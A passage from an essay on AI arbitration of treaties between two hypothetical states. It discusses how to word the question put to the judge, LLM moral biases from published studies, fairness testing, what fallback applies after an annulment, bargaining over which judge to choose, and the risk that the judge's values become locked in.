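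They would then have to word the question for the judge. Moorhouse's question about misjudgement works well for the Russians who sold their vouchers without knowing what a share was, but less well for moral discoveries. If evidence that digital workers suffer appeared only after the treaty began, neither country would have misjudged anything it could have known, so the treaty would stand. With slavery, the verdict would depend on what counts as knowable. A judge could find that the empires of 1750 should have known better, since Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against slavery in 1688, or that hardly anyone around them knew better. Asking instead whether the practice is wrong would avoid this difficulty but give the judge far more power.

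The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several language models with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. A model with that bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to end a treaty and when asked whether to keep it.

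The next step is to test the model. Some tests of fairness are easy to design. The parties could swap the countries' names, reverse the question or reorder the evidence, and reject a model whose verdict changed. Accuracy is harder to test because moral questions have no agreed answers. If North and East accept only a model that agrees with them on the cases they find obvious, they will build their present values into the judge.

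People may not agree on what makes a good judge. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy swayed the human judges more than precedent did. Some readers will think the model did better, but a judge of that kind is poorly suited to noticing when precedents are wrong. Both studies used models that newer systems have since surpassed, and neither tested a dispute between powerful states. Practical use has begun with much smaller matters. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on paper, with a human arbitrator reviewing its decisions.

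The parties also have to set a date for the ruling. After two years the judge may know little more than they did, but after fifty the workers may have suffered for most of that time, and both economies will depend on them. A fixed date at least prevents either side from calling for a ruling when it expects to win.

Finally, the parties have to decide what the judge can do. In Moorhouse's version, the model can rule for either side or cancel the bet, in which case both people keep their stakes. But a judge that cancels a peace treaty can leave two armed rivals with nothing to restrain them, so its value depends on what replaces the cancelled terms.

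As in the case for waiting, suppose the terms have a 70 per cent chance of being right and worth 100, and are otherwise worth nothing. Let *h* be the chance that the judge annuls wrong terms, and *f* the chance that it annuls right ones by mistake. If a fallback settlement worth 50 then takes effect, the treaty is worth

70 − 35*f* + 15*h*

compared with 70 without a judge. The judge is worth having if *h* is more than about 2.3 times *f*. But if annulment restarts the race and leaves the parties with only 10, the treaty is worth 70 − 63*f* + 3*h*, and *h* must be more than 21 times *f*. Even a very good judge may not manage that. North and East should therefore agree on the fallback before they give anyone the power to annul.

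### Bargaining over the judge

As Moorhouse admits, the parties would have to bargain over the judge itself. North would gain 30 from ending the use of digital workers, and East would lose 10. If one candidate judge had an 80 per cent chance of ending it and another had a 20 per cent chance, choosing the first over the second would gain North 18 on average and lose East 6. They would haggle over the judge much as they would have over the practice, for somewhat lower stakes.

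Uncertainty about how human judges will rule makes the choice of judge easier to accept. An AI model reduces that uncertainty, because anyone with a copy can ask it the question a thousand times before signing. If both sides know how it will rule, choosing the judge is the same as choosing the verdict, and the stakes return to 30 and 10. Choosing a model that doesn't exist yet would avoid this, but the parties couldn't test it for fairness before signing. They could agree on tests now and apply them later, but if the model failed, they would have to choose another, perhaps when both could predict its ruling.

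A broad power to annul also makes people rely less on the agreement, just as Madison feared that people would rely less on property rights if laws expired. Suppose that North can spend 30 today on a project that will return 5 a year for as long as the treaty lasts. If each year's return counts for nine-tenths of the one before, the project is worth 45 and North goes ahead. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the judge will void the treaty, the project is worth only 29.5 and North doesn't build it, even if the judge would never have used its power. Jefferson addressed a similar problem with public debts by proposing that France announce in its constitution that all future debts would be void after 19 years, so that lenders would know what they were risking. A fixed date for a ruling and narrow grounds for annulment would give people similar warning, which they don't get when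 old deals are voided retroactively on new grounds.

The judge's own values could also become permanent. Forethought's report *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. In a treaty with an AI judge, the exception would be the judge's decisions. If the judge always consults an unchanged copy of its original self, the parties have locked in that model's view of right and wrong, which may include mistakes its developer never noticed. If the judge keeps learning, they have promised to obey conclusions that neither party can foresee.

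According to the report, institutions that keep doing serious philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started, for instance if some form of moral realism is true. The choice of judge would then matter little, provided that the judge kept reflecting. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to agree, and there is no obvious reason to be more confident about AI systems trained by different companies.

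North and East could reduce these risks by limiting the judge's power. A ruling against a clause could start a countdown, after which the clause would lapse unless both countries renewed it. East would lose its veto over change, but the judge could not write new terms. A mistaken ruling against a ban on engineered plagues would do limited harm, because both countries would probably renew the ban, although one might demand something in return. However, the countries could also override a correct ruling when both profited from the wrong. If both wanted to keep their digital workers, they would renew the clause, and the judge could do nothing more for the workers.
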